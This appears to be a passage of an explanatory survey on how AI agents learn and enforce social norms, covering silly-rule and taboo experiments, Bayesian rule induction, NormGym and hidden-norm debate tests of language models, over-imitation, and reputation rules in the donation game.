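The team tested two other changes in Clean Up, with ten runs each. When each classifier trained only on sanctions that its own agent had observed, the group still beat the ordinary learners but did worse than with public sanctions, probably because each agent had far fewer examples. When the team set both α and β to 0.9, total reward fell slightly. At that setting, an agent that zaps a neighbour against its classifier's prediction loses 0.9, so it still gains if the zap gets it one more apple. The method therefore still works when agents have some incentive to misuse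 punishment. The team didn't test either change in Allelopathic Harvest, where the agents' tastes conflict.

All of this depends on violations leaving a visible trace. The classifier works from one image, and the paper acknowledges that this restricts the norms it can learn. Selling uncertified valves as certified, for example, doesn't change how the seller looks in an image.

### How a pointless rule can help

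If a group learns from violations but rarely breaks its important rules, extra rules could give it more to learn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a similar formal argument about *silly rules*, rules that a group enforces even though following them doesn't directly affect anyone else's welfare. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm at all times and carry far more than they need. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 and used 9. One man makes his arrows much longer and decorates them with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it.

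In the model, members repeatedly decide whether to stay in a group or leave it for a payoff of zero. In each interaction, one member is a potential victim and another is a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is the type who punishes. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Leaving aside the cost of punishing, the group is worth staying in only if more than half its members are punishers. Members don't know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they observe.

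Silly rules make it less risky to estimate the share of punishers. When a silly rule is broken, the victim has nothing at stake, but everyone still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if silly rules impose no burden, the benefit of being told the true share of punishers shrinks to zero as the fraction d of interactions that involve silly rules approaches 1, because members can learn the share themselves at almost no risk.

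In the proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − d) interactions and then decides whether to leave. With d = 0.9999, that is 100 interactions, and the expected number involving an important rule is only 0.01. The member therefore sees 100 bystanders at almost no risk. As d gets closer to 1, the number of bystanders grows without limit while the expected number of risky interactions approaches zero.

The paper then reports simulations of groups of 100, in which being a punisher slightly reduced a member's payoff in every interaction. In one test, 60 percent of members were punishers, but a shock had made everyone less sure of this. When 90 percent of interactions involved silly rules and the reduction in payoff was small enough, about three quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their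 members before stabilising. When the true share of punishers dropped to 40 percent, members were better off leaving, and the groups with many silly rules broke up faster than the others.

The benefit disappears when members already know the share of punishers, because punishing silly violations then lowers their payoffs without teaching them anything new. In this case, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when the loss was 0.02 per interaction. The result therefore supports having silly rules if they lower payoffs only slightly and people are unsure whether the group will enforce its important rules.

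An AI agent that can't tell silly rules from important ones may go wrong when it can't follow them all. A valve agent in a hurry, for example, should skip the customary greeting but still check the pressure rating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect an agent that can't tell the difference to cut back equally on every rule it has seen enforced. They also ask whether people would lose useful evidence about one another if many artificial agents joined a group and ignored its silly rules, but leave the question open.

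### The poisonous berry

A silly rule might also give agents practice at punishing. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested this with agents that had to learn everything, including how to aim, from raw images.

Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry colours was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had lowered its rewards. In some groups, no berry was taboo. In others, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating it marked the eater in a colour that only the other agents could see. In a third set of groups, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

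Any agent could punish another by firing a beam that took away 35 of the target's points. The shooter gained 15 points for hitting a marked agent and lost 20 for hitting an unmarked one. Each hit therefore reduced the group's total, by 20 points if the target was marked and by 55 if it was not.

Only groups with a taboo learned to avoid the poison, because the punishment beam hurt agents soon after they ate. These groups also earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Their agents first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then got better at shooting marked ones, and only then stopped eating the forbidden berries, since avoiding a taboo benefits an agent only once others can enforce it.

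The second, pointless taboo gave agents more early violations to practise punishing. This practice carried over between taboos because aiming at a marked agent is the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas agents have to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. Agents got better at punishing, and then learned to avoid the poison faster and more thoroughly. In the middle of training, groups with two taboos earned more than groups with one, even though they spent effort enforcing a ban on a harmless berry. Some groups with one taboo also relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, but no group with two did.

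Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also tested agents alone in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos were slower to approach the poisonous berry and quicker to punish. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came from some accident of how the eight agents moved around each other. (The two papers report identical test statistics for the gain in reward, so they count as one experiment on that point.)

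The evidence that practice is the cause is mixed. Among the 15 groups with one taboo, those that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). Among the 15 with two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be chance, though all of those groups punished a lot early on, so there was less variation to measure. The advantage in total reward was also temporary. When the team divided training into ten periods, the advantage was statistically significant in three, or two after correcting for the number of tests.

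The 2020 experiments also varied the game. The advantage tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or slower poison, but it did not rise steadily. It was largest with eight players, the number in the standard game.

This benefit probably matters less for a language model agent, which can already write a complaint and doesn't need to learn to aim a beam. The information benefit in the earlier model could still apply, since the agent has to find out whether a particular group enforces its rules. The berry experiments also don't explain where norms come from, because the researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing. Agents with the Classifier Norm Model, by contrast, settled on their own norms.

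### Inferring the rule from what people give up

The agents in these games learn a norm from violations, so they can't learn it when nobody breaks it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn from compliance. For example, if an agent sees everyone walk past ripe apples they would like to eat, it infers that there is probably a rule against taking them.

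Their learner starts with a list of candidate rules, each with a prior probability. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and others are obligations, such as paying the cleaner within 30 steps. The learner assumes that the other agents know the rules, mostly follow them and otherwise pursue their own rewards. For each candidate, it calculates how likely the observed action would be if that rule were in force. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the candidate's probability, which is proportional to the old probability times that likelihood.

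Suppose the learner gives the territory rule a probability of 10 percent. It sees an agent next to a neighbour's apple. Without the rule, taking the apple is worth 1 to the agent and leaving it is worth 0. If the rule exists, breaking it subtracts 2 from the value of taking the apple, which becomes −1. Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, this one assumes that agents choose each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. An agent therefore leaves the apple with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.269, if there is no rule, and with probability 1/(1 + 1/e), or 0.731, if there is one.

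The agent leaves the apple. The probability of the rule is now

(0.731 × 0.10) / (0.731 × 0.10 + 0.269 × 0.90) = 0.23

Further refusals by this agent or others raise it quickly:

| Apples left alone | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 6 | 98% |

In this example, one agent taking an apple cancels out one refusal. A bigger sacrifice is stronger evidence. If the apple were worth 3 instead of 1, one refusal would raise the probability from 10 to 39 percent. So the learner needs a good idea of what others want. A purchasing agent could learn a lot from a rival that loses a big contract by describing its valves as uncertified, but only if it knows that the rival wanted the contract.

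In the experiments, one learner observed three experienced agents that followed five rules, and it considered 68 candidate rules. It became confident of most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learned from punishment needed millions. The researchers helped it considerably by supplying the list of candidates, a reasonably accurate model of the environment and a full view of every agent's actions.

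The learner also inferred too many rules. At the end of the runs with five rules, it had found 83 percent of the real ones on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it inferred were real, or roughly four real rules and nine imaginary ones. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. The river never got that dirty, because the others kept cleaning it. The learner also missed a real rule, that farmers must pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners around to pay them and often failed. The learner gave this rule a probability of only 0.4 on average, because it couldn't distinguish a rule that agents struggle to follow from one that doesn't exist.

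Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tried replacing old agents with newcomers. Prohibitions on overeating survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even with lifetimes of 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role and a newcomer had only one other agent in that role to learn from. Three learners that started with no established rules still came to agree on some, many of them silly. Arbitrary norms can therefore arise without punishment if agents guess at rules, follow their guesses and take each other's behaviour as confirmation.

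No agent in these experiments punishes anyone. The researchers gave each agent a built-in penalty for breaking any rule it believed existed, because they reasoned that designers can often give machines a preference for complying. A developer can do this for its own agents but not for a competitor's. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that sanctions matter when one can't control other agents' preferences. In their framework, a sanction would be both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to obey it, and researchers could vary the strength of each effect separately. In the Classifier Norm Model, the same zap already has both effects, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

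They also suggested that a language model could remove the need for a hand-made list of rules by proposing the candidates itself, or by judging whether an action complies with a rule written in ordinary English. Later work has moved in that direction. NormGym, for example, is an environment for testing language models that face an unfamiliar norm. Other researchers have trained reinforcement learning agents to use reputations.

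## Testing whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm

Unlike the small networks in those games, a language model has already learned a great deal about norms from its training text, because people write about them constantly. This makes it hard to test whether the model has learned a norm from social feedback. If the valve agent enters a new market and describes its goods honestly, its conduct doesn't show whether it learned to do so from how buyers there treat liars or from training text that says one shouldn't lie to customers.

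Many existing tests can't tell these apart. Social Chemistry has models reason about everyday situations using rules of thumb that people wrote, and Social IQa consists of multiple-choice questions about familiar social interactions. A model can score well on both without being able to learn anything new. Researchers who want to measure learning therefore invent norms that a model is very unlikely to have read about, such as writing "plok" instead of "therefore". (These are silly rules, like the taboo on a harmless berry, but here they serve to make sure that the model starts out ignorant.)

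### Normative competence

These tests are meant to measure *normative competence*. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define it as the ability to notice social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust one's later behaviour accordingly. The valve agent would need this ability to work out why a factory had stopped answering its emails.

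Hadfield thinks alignment depends on a model's ability to learn unfamiliar norms. Developers commonly train a model on people's choices between two answers, or train it to follow a document of written principles. Hadfield objects that both methods treat norms as data to extract and store, when people continually dispute, settle and revise them. A phrase like "due process" is deliberately general and means little without courts to decide what it requires in a particular case. In one of her examples, a developer teaches an image generator that it is bad to draw only white men, and a user then asks for German soldiers in 1943. A human designer who was unsure what the user wanted would ask what the pictures were for, since a history professor and the writer of a musical may want different things.

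People don't need a stored list of norms, and Hadfield claims that a person placed in any human community, in any period, could work out its norms by watching.

According to the essay, the existing methods are worth pursuing, but any attempt to write values, laws or norms into AI systems will almost surely fail. This prediction seems too strong, since a developer may well want to train an agent in advance to be honest about pressure ratings rather than rely on one that adapts to whatever its customers punish. The argument is much more convincing for local and fast-changing norms.

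*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* also defines norms through sanctions. It counts a behaviour towards strangers as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. Among friends and family, what is appropriate depends on the history of the relationship. The definition covers norms that nobody can put into words, so an agent could follow a norm without being able to state it. A tester should therefore check both what the agent does and the rule it states.

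Hadfield and her co-authors also want agents to help enforce norms. The tests below don't cover this, because the newcomer can choose whether to comply but cannot punish anyone.

### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) puts a language model into a simple grid world as a newcomer. The world has ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a library. Each layout has six to ten agents, who each belong to one of three groups marked by shirt colour. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it moves one square or waits. Everyone is subject to a norm that the newcomer doesn't know.

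The team wrote 50 such norms in four families:

- **Access** (12 norms) limits where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 norms) limits how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16 norms) sets the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag that starts to the right.
- **Allocation** (11 norms) divides up shared things. In one case, orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right.

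An agent that breaks the norm loses 20 points and is marked for one step with a red X that everyone can see. Each of the two goals earns 10 points, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. Because an agent that knows the norm has no incentive to break it, the test measures whether a model can discover the norm.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. One of the scripted agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see violations. After each step, the model writes down its current guess at the norm and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then take the last guess and, without changing it further, give it to the model in 300 test episodes, three per norm in the café and three per norm in a layout it hasn't seen. They design each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm.

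Their main measure is *joint success*, which requires reaching both goals without a single violation. An agent that never moves would score well on violations alone, because it breaks few rules. As a comparison, they trained small networks by trial and error, with a separate network for each norm and a million steps of practice. These networks waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes they did nothing but wait.

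The table gives the results in percent. The last column gives half credit for reaching one goal.

| Newcomer | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Best trial-and-error network | 12.7 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
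| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Humans, best result per norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Four smaller models with public parameters scored at most 3.3 percent in the café, but they reached no more than half of their goals, so their scores are weak evidence about norms in particular.

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its joint success by almost 47 points, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. What the models did learn carried over fairly well to new layouts.

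The ranking of the top two models is less certain. Each model learned each norm only once, so its three café episodes for that norm depend on the same guess and tend to succeed or fail together. With 50 norms, an 11-point lead could be partly luck. The two models also had different strengths. Opus 5 succeeded in 67 percent of queueing episodes and 30 percent of allocation episodes, compared with 21 percent and 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

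The human figure also needs care, because Li and colleagues report the best person's result for each norm. They only wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. Fifty people each attempted two norms drawn from a random half of the list, or four people per norm. If each of four people independently had a 41 percent chance of success, for example, at least one would succeed 88 percent of the time. The average person could therefore be worse at this than Opus 5, but we can't tell from the study.

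### What the models learned from

The models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the newcomer kept breaking the norm and getting penalised for it. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every guess from 1 to 7 against the true norm. Human raters agreed with about 70 percent of a sample of these ratings and disagreed with 14 percent, but they saw GPT-5.6 Sol's rating and reasons first, which probably made them more likely to agree.

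The newcomer's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move when a member of another group was within six squares. Other agents made 173 such moves between steps 40 and 96 without being penalised, but the model kept this guess until it was itself penalised at step 96. Its memory covered only the last ten steps, which would still have included about 30 of those moves on average.

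Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner inferred rules from compliance by choosing from a ready-made list. A language model, however, must generate a rival explanation before it can drop the one it has. Participants in the study said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

The way the test presents its evidence may explain part of the gap. According to the appendix, the newcomer's own sanctions are reported in words, both in the prompt and in its notes on past steps, while other agents' sanctions appear as a red X in the picture. A model that reads text better than images would then learn more from its own mistakes than from others', whatever its social abilities. This difference in format can't explain why the model ignored other agents' compliance, since the prompt also lists where those agents are.

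If the result carries over to commerce, an agent selling valves that ignores what happens to other sellers will have to lose a customer of its own to learn each norm, and public sanctions will lose much of their value.

Many guesses also contained rules that didn't exist. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules for a single norm, and 43 percent of its rules were invented, most often about areas to avoid. For one queueing norm, it correctly identified the queue but added a required exit route and several places where nobody should stand. It still had the best score, probably because obeying an imaginary restriction adds only a few steps, each with a 0.1-point penalty, while a real violation loses 20 points. But a purchasing agent that invented restrictions at this rate would turn down many good deals.

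### Training a small model to do better

Li and colleagues then *fine-tuned* (further trained) a small existing model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They did a separate training run for each family, so the test norms were always variants of ones the model had practised.

The exercises for the model included picking the true norm from a list, choosing an action that complied with it, and judging whether another agent's move broke it. Combining the last two worked best, raising joint success on the unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7 percent, or about 7 of 51 episodes. No single exercise raised it above 3.9 percent.

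The model did learn the exercises. After practising judgment alone, it judged 80 percent of moves correctly, up from 53 percent, but its joint success stayed at zero. Some of the gain from the combined training may come from better navigation, since the model also reached 44 percent of its goals instead of 23.5 percent. Its guesses still barely changed after it saw other agents sanctioned. A model this small may be a poor candidate for this training, and nobody has yet reported trying it on a large one.

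### A debate that shuts out newcomers

A red X on the exact step where the violation happened is an unusually clear sanction. The other main test uses a vaguer sanction and gives the newcomer a *normative module*, a separate component for working out the group's norms and applying them to the agent's next action.

The design comes from *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024), which studies how one newcomer could fit into a group with existing norms, whereas the Classifier Norm Model trains a whole group. In its fruit-harvesting game, one or more institutions announce which behaviour is acceptable, and the group may follow only one of them, or none. The module learns from other agents' behaviour which institution the group treats as authoritative, then weighs each possible action by the sanctions it would bring. Agents with a module found the right institution faster than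 agents without one, and were better at ignoring an institution that nobody obeyed. However, the other agents followed fixed programs, and an institution had already put the rule into words.

Wynn and colleagues removed the announcements in an experiment where two copies of GPT-5 nano discuss hard multiple-choice exam questions with a newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B. The newcomer gets more answers right when it can read the others' reasoning, but they share it only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm. Otherwise, they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more and more over 50 questions.

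There are 48 norms, all about how to write. Some are formatting rules, such as including a dagger symbol or writing exactly three paragraphs. Others require made-up words, such as "zorbax" at the beginning of every message.

The team first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten debates. It almost never followed the norm, even when the team used a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. The newcomer's accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 percent.

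The memory-only newcomer may have failed partly because nobody told it there was a norm. Its instructions said that if the others were unwilling to engage, it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion. That advice is reasonable if the others are shy, but it doesn't help if they are punishing the newcomer. In NormGym, by contrast, the model must write down a guess at the norm at every step, so the task itself reveals that there is one. The newcomer therefore failed to recognise that a sanction had happened, a step that NormGym skips.

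The modules supply that missing step, since most of their prompts state that the group follows a hidden rule. Each module rewrites the newcomer's draft before it goes out, often with a stronger model than the newcomer itself. Wynn and colleagues compared four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrites the draft to match the way the others write, without stating any rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first states the rule in a sentence or two and then applies it.
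- *Contrastive* compares messages from members with messages that the group refused.
- *Theory of Mind* guesses what each member believes the norm is and combines the guesses.

All of them helped in some cases, but very unevenly. Direct Edit did best overall and followed the norm about 61 percent of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent when it ran on Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models with detailed results, but only 12 percent on GPT-5 nano and 6 percent on Qwen3 8B. A wrong guess at the rule ruins every message that follows from it. (The paper's text and its table give different averages for some individual norms, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.)

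More elaborate reasoning didn't help much. When the Theory of Mind module also predicted what the members thought of the newcomer, its rate on six norms rose from 20.0 to 21.1 percent.

Unsurprisingly, adding a symbol was easy for the modules and using a word exactly twice was hard. Other differences are odd. Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6 percent of the time when that was the norm. The two rules differ only in the word, so a learner that had learned the idea of a required opening word should do about equally well on both.

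### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues also gave individual members of the group harmless habits that no norm required, such as adding a star or using the word "side", and never sanctioned the newcomer for leaving them out. They then counted how often the newcomer copied these habits. Psychologists call such copying *over-imitation* when children do it.

The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module's rule also included the star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Evidence against the extra items was available, because each habit belonged to only one member and the group still accepted the other member's messages.

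Over-imitation isn't always a mistake, because a newcomer that doesn't know what matters should copy everything if stars have no downside and being shut out does. To give copying a downside, the team limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copies the sonnet has little room left for the answer or the norm. Wynn and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children copied less when they had something to lose by copying pointless actions.

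The modules did not become more selective. Accuracy and norm-following both fell sharply for nearly all of them, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues infer from this that the modules kept copying, which is plausible because those that copied most had the largest drops.

The paper's broader conclusion, that the models imitate without understanding what is enforced, is better supported for some modules than for others. The Direct Edit prompt tells the model to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts. A sonnet is one of those patterns, so a model that copies it is following instructions. The Contrastive prompt instead asks for the simplest rule that separates accepted messages from refused ones. That module still copied, though less, which is real evidence that the model has trouble working out which behaviour a sanction is for.

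### Why the two studies disagree about imitation

Li and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight but did worse on the two norms that forbid a particular door. The main text says the model never mistook the habit for the norm, but according to the appendix it did so in one of the two failures, taking the pauses for rules about queueing and giving way.

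GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models in the debate study, which probably explains some of the difference. But strength alone didn't prevent over-imitation in that study, since Gemma 4 31B was the best at following norms and still did badly when copying became a disadvantage.

The studies also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted copied habits. Li and colleagues counted errands completed without a violation, so a newcomer could pause after every move and still get a perfect score if it finished within 100 steps. Most of the heavy copiers in the debates would have scored well on a similar measure until the word limit was introduced. In addition, the model had already mastered all eight norms, so the check didn't test norms that are difficult for it.

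The feedback also differs. In NormGym, a model can repeatedly see a habit without a red X, and each X that does appear marks a single move. In the debates, a refusal applies to a whole message, which might have failed for many reasons. In one respect NormGym should be harder, since all its agents shared the extra habit, making it easier to mistake for a norm than a habit that only one member has.

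The two results are therefore compatible. A strong model with clear feedback can usually follow a simple norm despite distractions, while weaker models with vague feedback follow norms partly by copying indiscriminately. Neither study shows whether GPT-5.6 Sol would copy the sonnet. To find out, one could put the model in the debate, tell it that a norm exists, and count the habits it copies, once with bare refusals and once with refusals that point to the offending sentence.

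GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when someone told it the norm as when it had to work it out. So for now, a factory that wants a supplier's agent to learn its norms should reply that it won't buy the batch because there was no certificate, rather than stay silent.

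## Choosing a reputation rule that makes cooperation pay

An agent that has worked out a group's norm still needs a reason to follow it. In the video-game experiments, the reason was that other agents could fire a beam that took away points, but the designers had to reward them for firing it. Punishing through reputation is less of a burden on the punisher, because a wholesaler that refuses a favour to a cheat also saves the cost of the favour.

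Researchers study this with the *donation game*. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Suppose a wholesaler has run out of a valve that its customer needs today, and another wholesaler's agent could send one. Sending it costs the donor 1 and saves the recipient a sale worth 3. If all wholesalers do this, each gains 2 for every valve it sends and valve it receives in return. But a wholesaler would gain 3 per valve by accepting them and never sending any, so the game is a social dilemma.

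Wholesalers that meet every week can return each other's favours. In a large market, two wholesalers may never meet again, and cooperation then depends on *indirect reciprocity*, in which each helps those who have a record of helping others and is helped in turn by someone else.

### When a good record is worth its cost

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) found in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that cooperation can be advantageous only if the probability q that a donor knows the recipient's record is larger than c/b, where c is what the donor gives up by helping and b is what the recipient gains.

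To see why, take a population of agents who help everyone except those they know to have a bad record, and suppose each agent gives and receives equally often. For each favour it gives and each it receives, an agent that always helps earns b − c. An agent that never helps pays nothing, but gets help only from donors who haven't heard about it, so it earns (1 − q)b. Helping pays if

b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

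With b = 3 and c = 1, helping earns more than free riding only if donors know the recipient's record more than a third of the time. If they know it half the time, a helper earns 2 and a free rider earns 1.5. If they know it a fifth of the time, the helper still earns 2, but the free rider earns 2.4.

The agent also has to be patient, because it pays now and gets help later. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, derive the condition for a game in which agents alternate between donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. The *discount factor* γ is the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round away, compared with the same payoff now. An agent that helps now and keeps helping expects

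−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

If everyone hears about a refusal and nobody helps the refuser again, refusing is worth 0. Helping is therefore at least as good as refusing if γ ≥ c/b, which is again a third in the valve example. Helping is worth 0.67 when γ = 0.5 but −0.42 when γ = 0.2, so in the second case the agent should keep its valve.

When records are patchy and agents are also impatient, the two conditions combine into a stricter one. An agent that never helps expects γ(1 − q)b / (1 − γ²), so always helping is at least as good only if γ × q ≥ c/b. An agent with γ = 0.5 whose record half the donors know passes each test separately but fails the combined one, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is below c/b. It expects 1.0 from never helping and 0.67 from always helping. A developer who checked only the separate tests for visibility and patience would wrongly conclude that this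 agent has a reason to cooperate.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If nobody else helps, a good record brings no benefit, and Zhu and colleagues note that universal defection is always an equilibrium (no agent gains by changing only its own conduct). When everyone knows which round is the last, universal defection is the only equilibrium. The donor in the last round has no further use for a good record, so it refuses to help. A good record is then useless in the round before as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

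### What should count as a bad record

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on what a bad record is. Nowak and Sigmund used *image scoring*, under which helping raises an agent's score and refusing lowers it, whoever the recipient is. This discourages agents from punishing free riders, because they can do so only by refusing to help, which lowers their own scores.

A rule based on *standing* fixes this by counting a refusal to help against a donor only if the recipient was in good standing. *Stern judging* also counts helping a bad recipient against the donor. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, write such rules as yes-or-no answers to four questions: whether it is good to help a good recipient, to refuse a good one, to help a bad one, and to refuse a bad one. Image scoring is then yes, no, yes, no. The simplest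 version of standing is yes, no, yes, yes, and stern judging is yes, no, no, yes.

Here is one sequence of moves under all three. Ames, Bell, Cole and Dunn are wholesalers that all start with good reputations.

| Move | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell refuses Ames | Bell becomes bad | Bell becomes bad | Bell becomes bad |
| Cole refuses Bell | Cole becomes bad | Cole stays good | Cole stays good |
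| Dunn helps Bell | Dunn stays good | Dunn stays good | Dunn becomes bad |

The system needs someone to refuse Bell, but under image scoring, Cole's refusal gives it the same bad reputation as Bell. The next wholesaler that refuses Cole will get one too. If Cole cares about its reputation, it should send Bell the valve, and if everyone reasons this way, Bell goes unpunished for its own refusal.

The proof that Zhu and colleagues give for a game with gossip has the same difficulty. In their proposed equilibrium, recipients report honestly, and donors refuse to help anyone whom a recipient has ever reported for refusing. A donor with a clean record that meets a known defector must therefore refuse, but the defector then honestly reports the refusal and the donor loses all future help. A sufficiently patient donor would rather help the defector, so the strategy isn't an equilibrium in that situation.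 The result should survive if everyone excuses refusals to help agents who already have a bad report, which amounts to replacing image scoring with standing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for good rules systematically in two papers, in 2004 and 2006. They considered every rule that judges a donor by its action, its own reputation and the recipient's reputation. That makes eight situations to judge and so 256 rules, which they combined with 16 ways of acting on reputations. Eight of the 4,096 combinations kept cooperation high and resisted invasion by free riders, and researchers now call them the *leading eight*. All eight agree on three principles:

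- A donor that helps a good recipient becomes good, even if it was bad before.
- A donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good.

These principles settle five of the eight situations. Each of the other three can be settled in either of two ways, which gives eight rules (2 × 2 × 2). Simple standing and stern judging are two of these rules.

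The equations that Pires and colleagues use show how much the choice of rule matters once agents make mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of intended favours fail and observers misjudge 1 percent of what they see. Suppose also that all agents share the same opinions, help the good and refuse the bad. In the long run, 98 percent of agents then have a good reputation under simple standing or stern judging, but only 34 percent do under image scoring. This is because image scoring gives each donor the reputation of whoever it last met, so the effect of every accidental refusal is passed along, and only observers' mistakes offset this.

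Image scoring looks much better when some agents help everyone. If half the population does, 96 percent of agents are in good standing under the same equations. But free riders exploit those generous agents, so this improvement isn't reliable.

### When observers disagree

The leading eight rules need observers to agree about who is good. Suppose the observers use stern judging, and Cole misreads a delivery notice and decides that Bell, who has done nothing wrong, is bad. Dunn reads the notice correctly and still considers Bell good. When Ames helps Bell, Dunn approves, but Cole marks Ames down for helping someone bad. Cole later refuses Ames, and Dunn marks Cole down for refusing a good wholesaler. That one misreading leaves Cole and Dunn disagreeing about Bell, Ames and Cole himself.

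In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) let agents form their own opinions, with occasional errors of perception, and let strategies compete. Most of the leading-eight strategies stopped being stable. Even when one of the eight took over, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

Gossip can bring opinions back together. Pires and colleagues use a model, due to Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in which one agent at a time adopts another agent's opinion. After as many such exchanges as there are agents, disagreement falls to about 37 percent of its original level. Solving the equations for a population that helps the good and refuses the bad, again with 1 percent errors of each kind, gives these shares of good reputations:

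| Rule | Private opinions | As many exchanges as agents | Fully shared opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Simple standing | 88% | 97% | 98% |
| Stern judging | 50% | 94% | 98% |

Stern judging does as well as any rule when opinions are public, but falls to chance level when they are private. It uses the recipient's reputation in every judgment, so each disagreement creates more. Simple standing approves of helping any recipient, which leaves observers less to disagree about. Image scoring ignores the recipient, so disagreement doesn't affect it, but it does badly even when opinions are public. These figures also overstate how well all three rules work, because they leave out the spread of free riders, which Hilbe and colleagues included.

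A marketplace for AI agents could avoid most of the problem by publishing one rating of each agent for all the others to use, though an error in that rating would mislead everyone at once. Agents could instead keep their opinions private but record them as graded scores. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) that graded scores correct errors better than a plain good or bad. A single misreading moves a graded score only slightly and usually doesn't change how anyone treats the agent.

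### Whether learning agents find a rule unaided

Theorists can write down a good rule, but it would be convenient if agents discovered one by themselves. The early evidence was discouraging. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) had agents learn the donation game by trial and error while seeing public reputation labels. The agents learned to cooperate only when some of the population played a fixed strategy or the designers added an extra reward.

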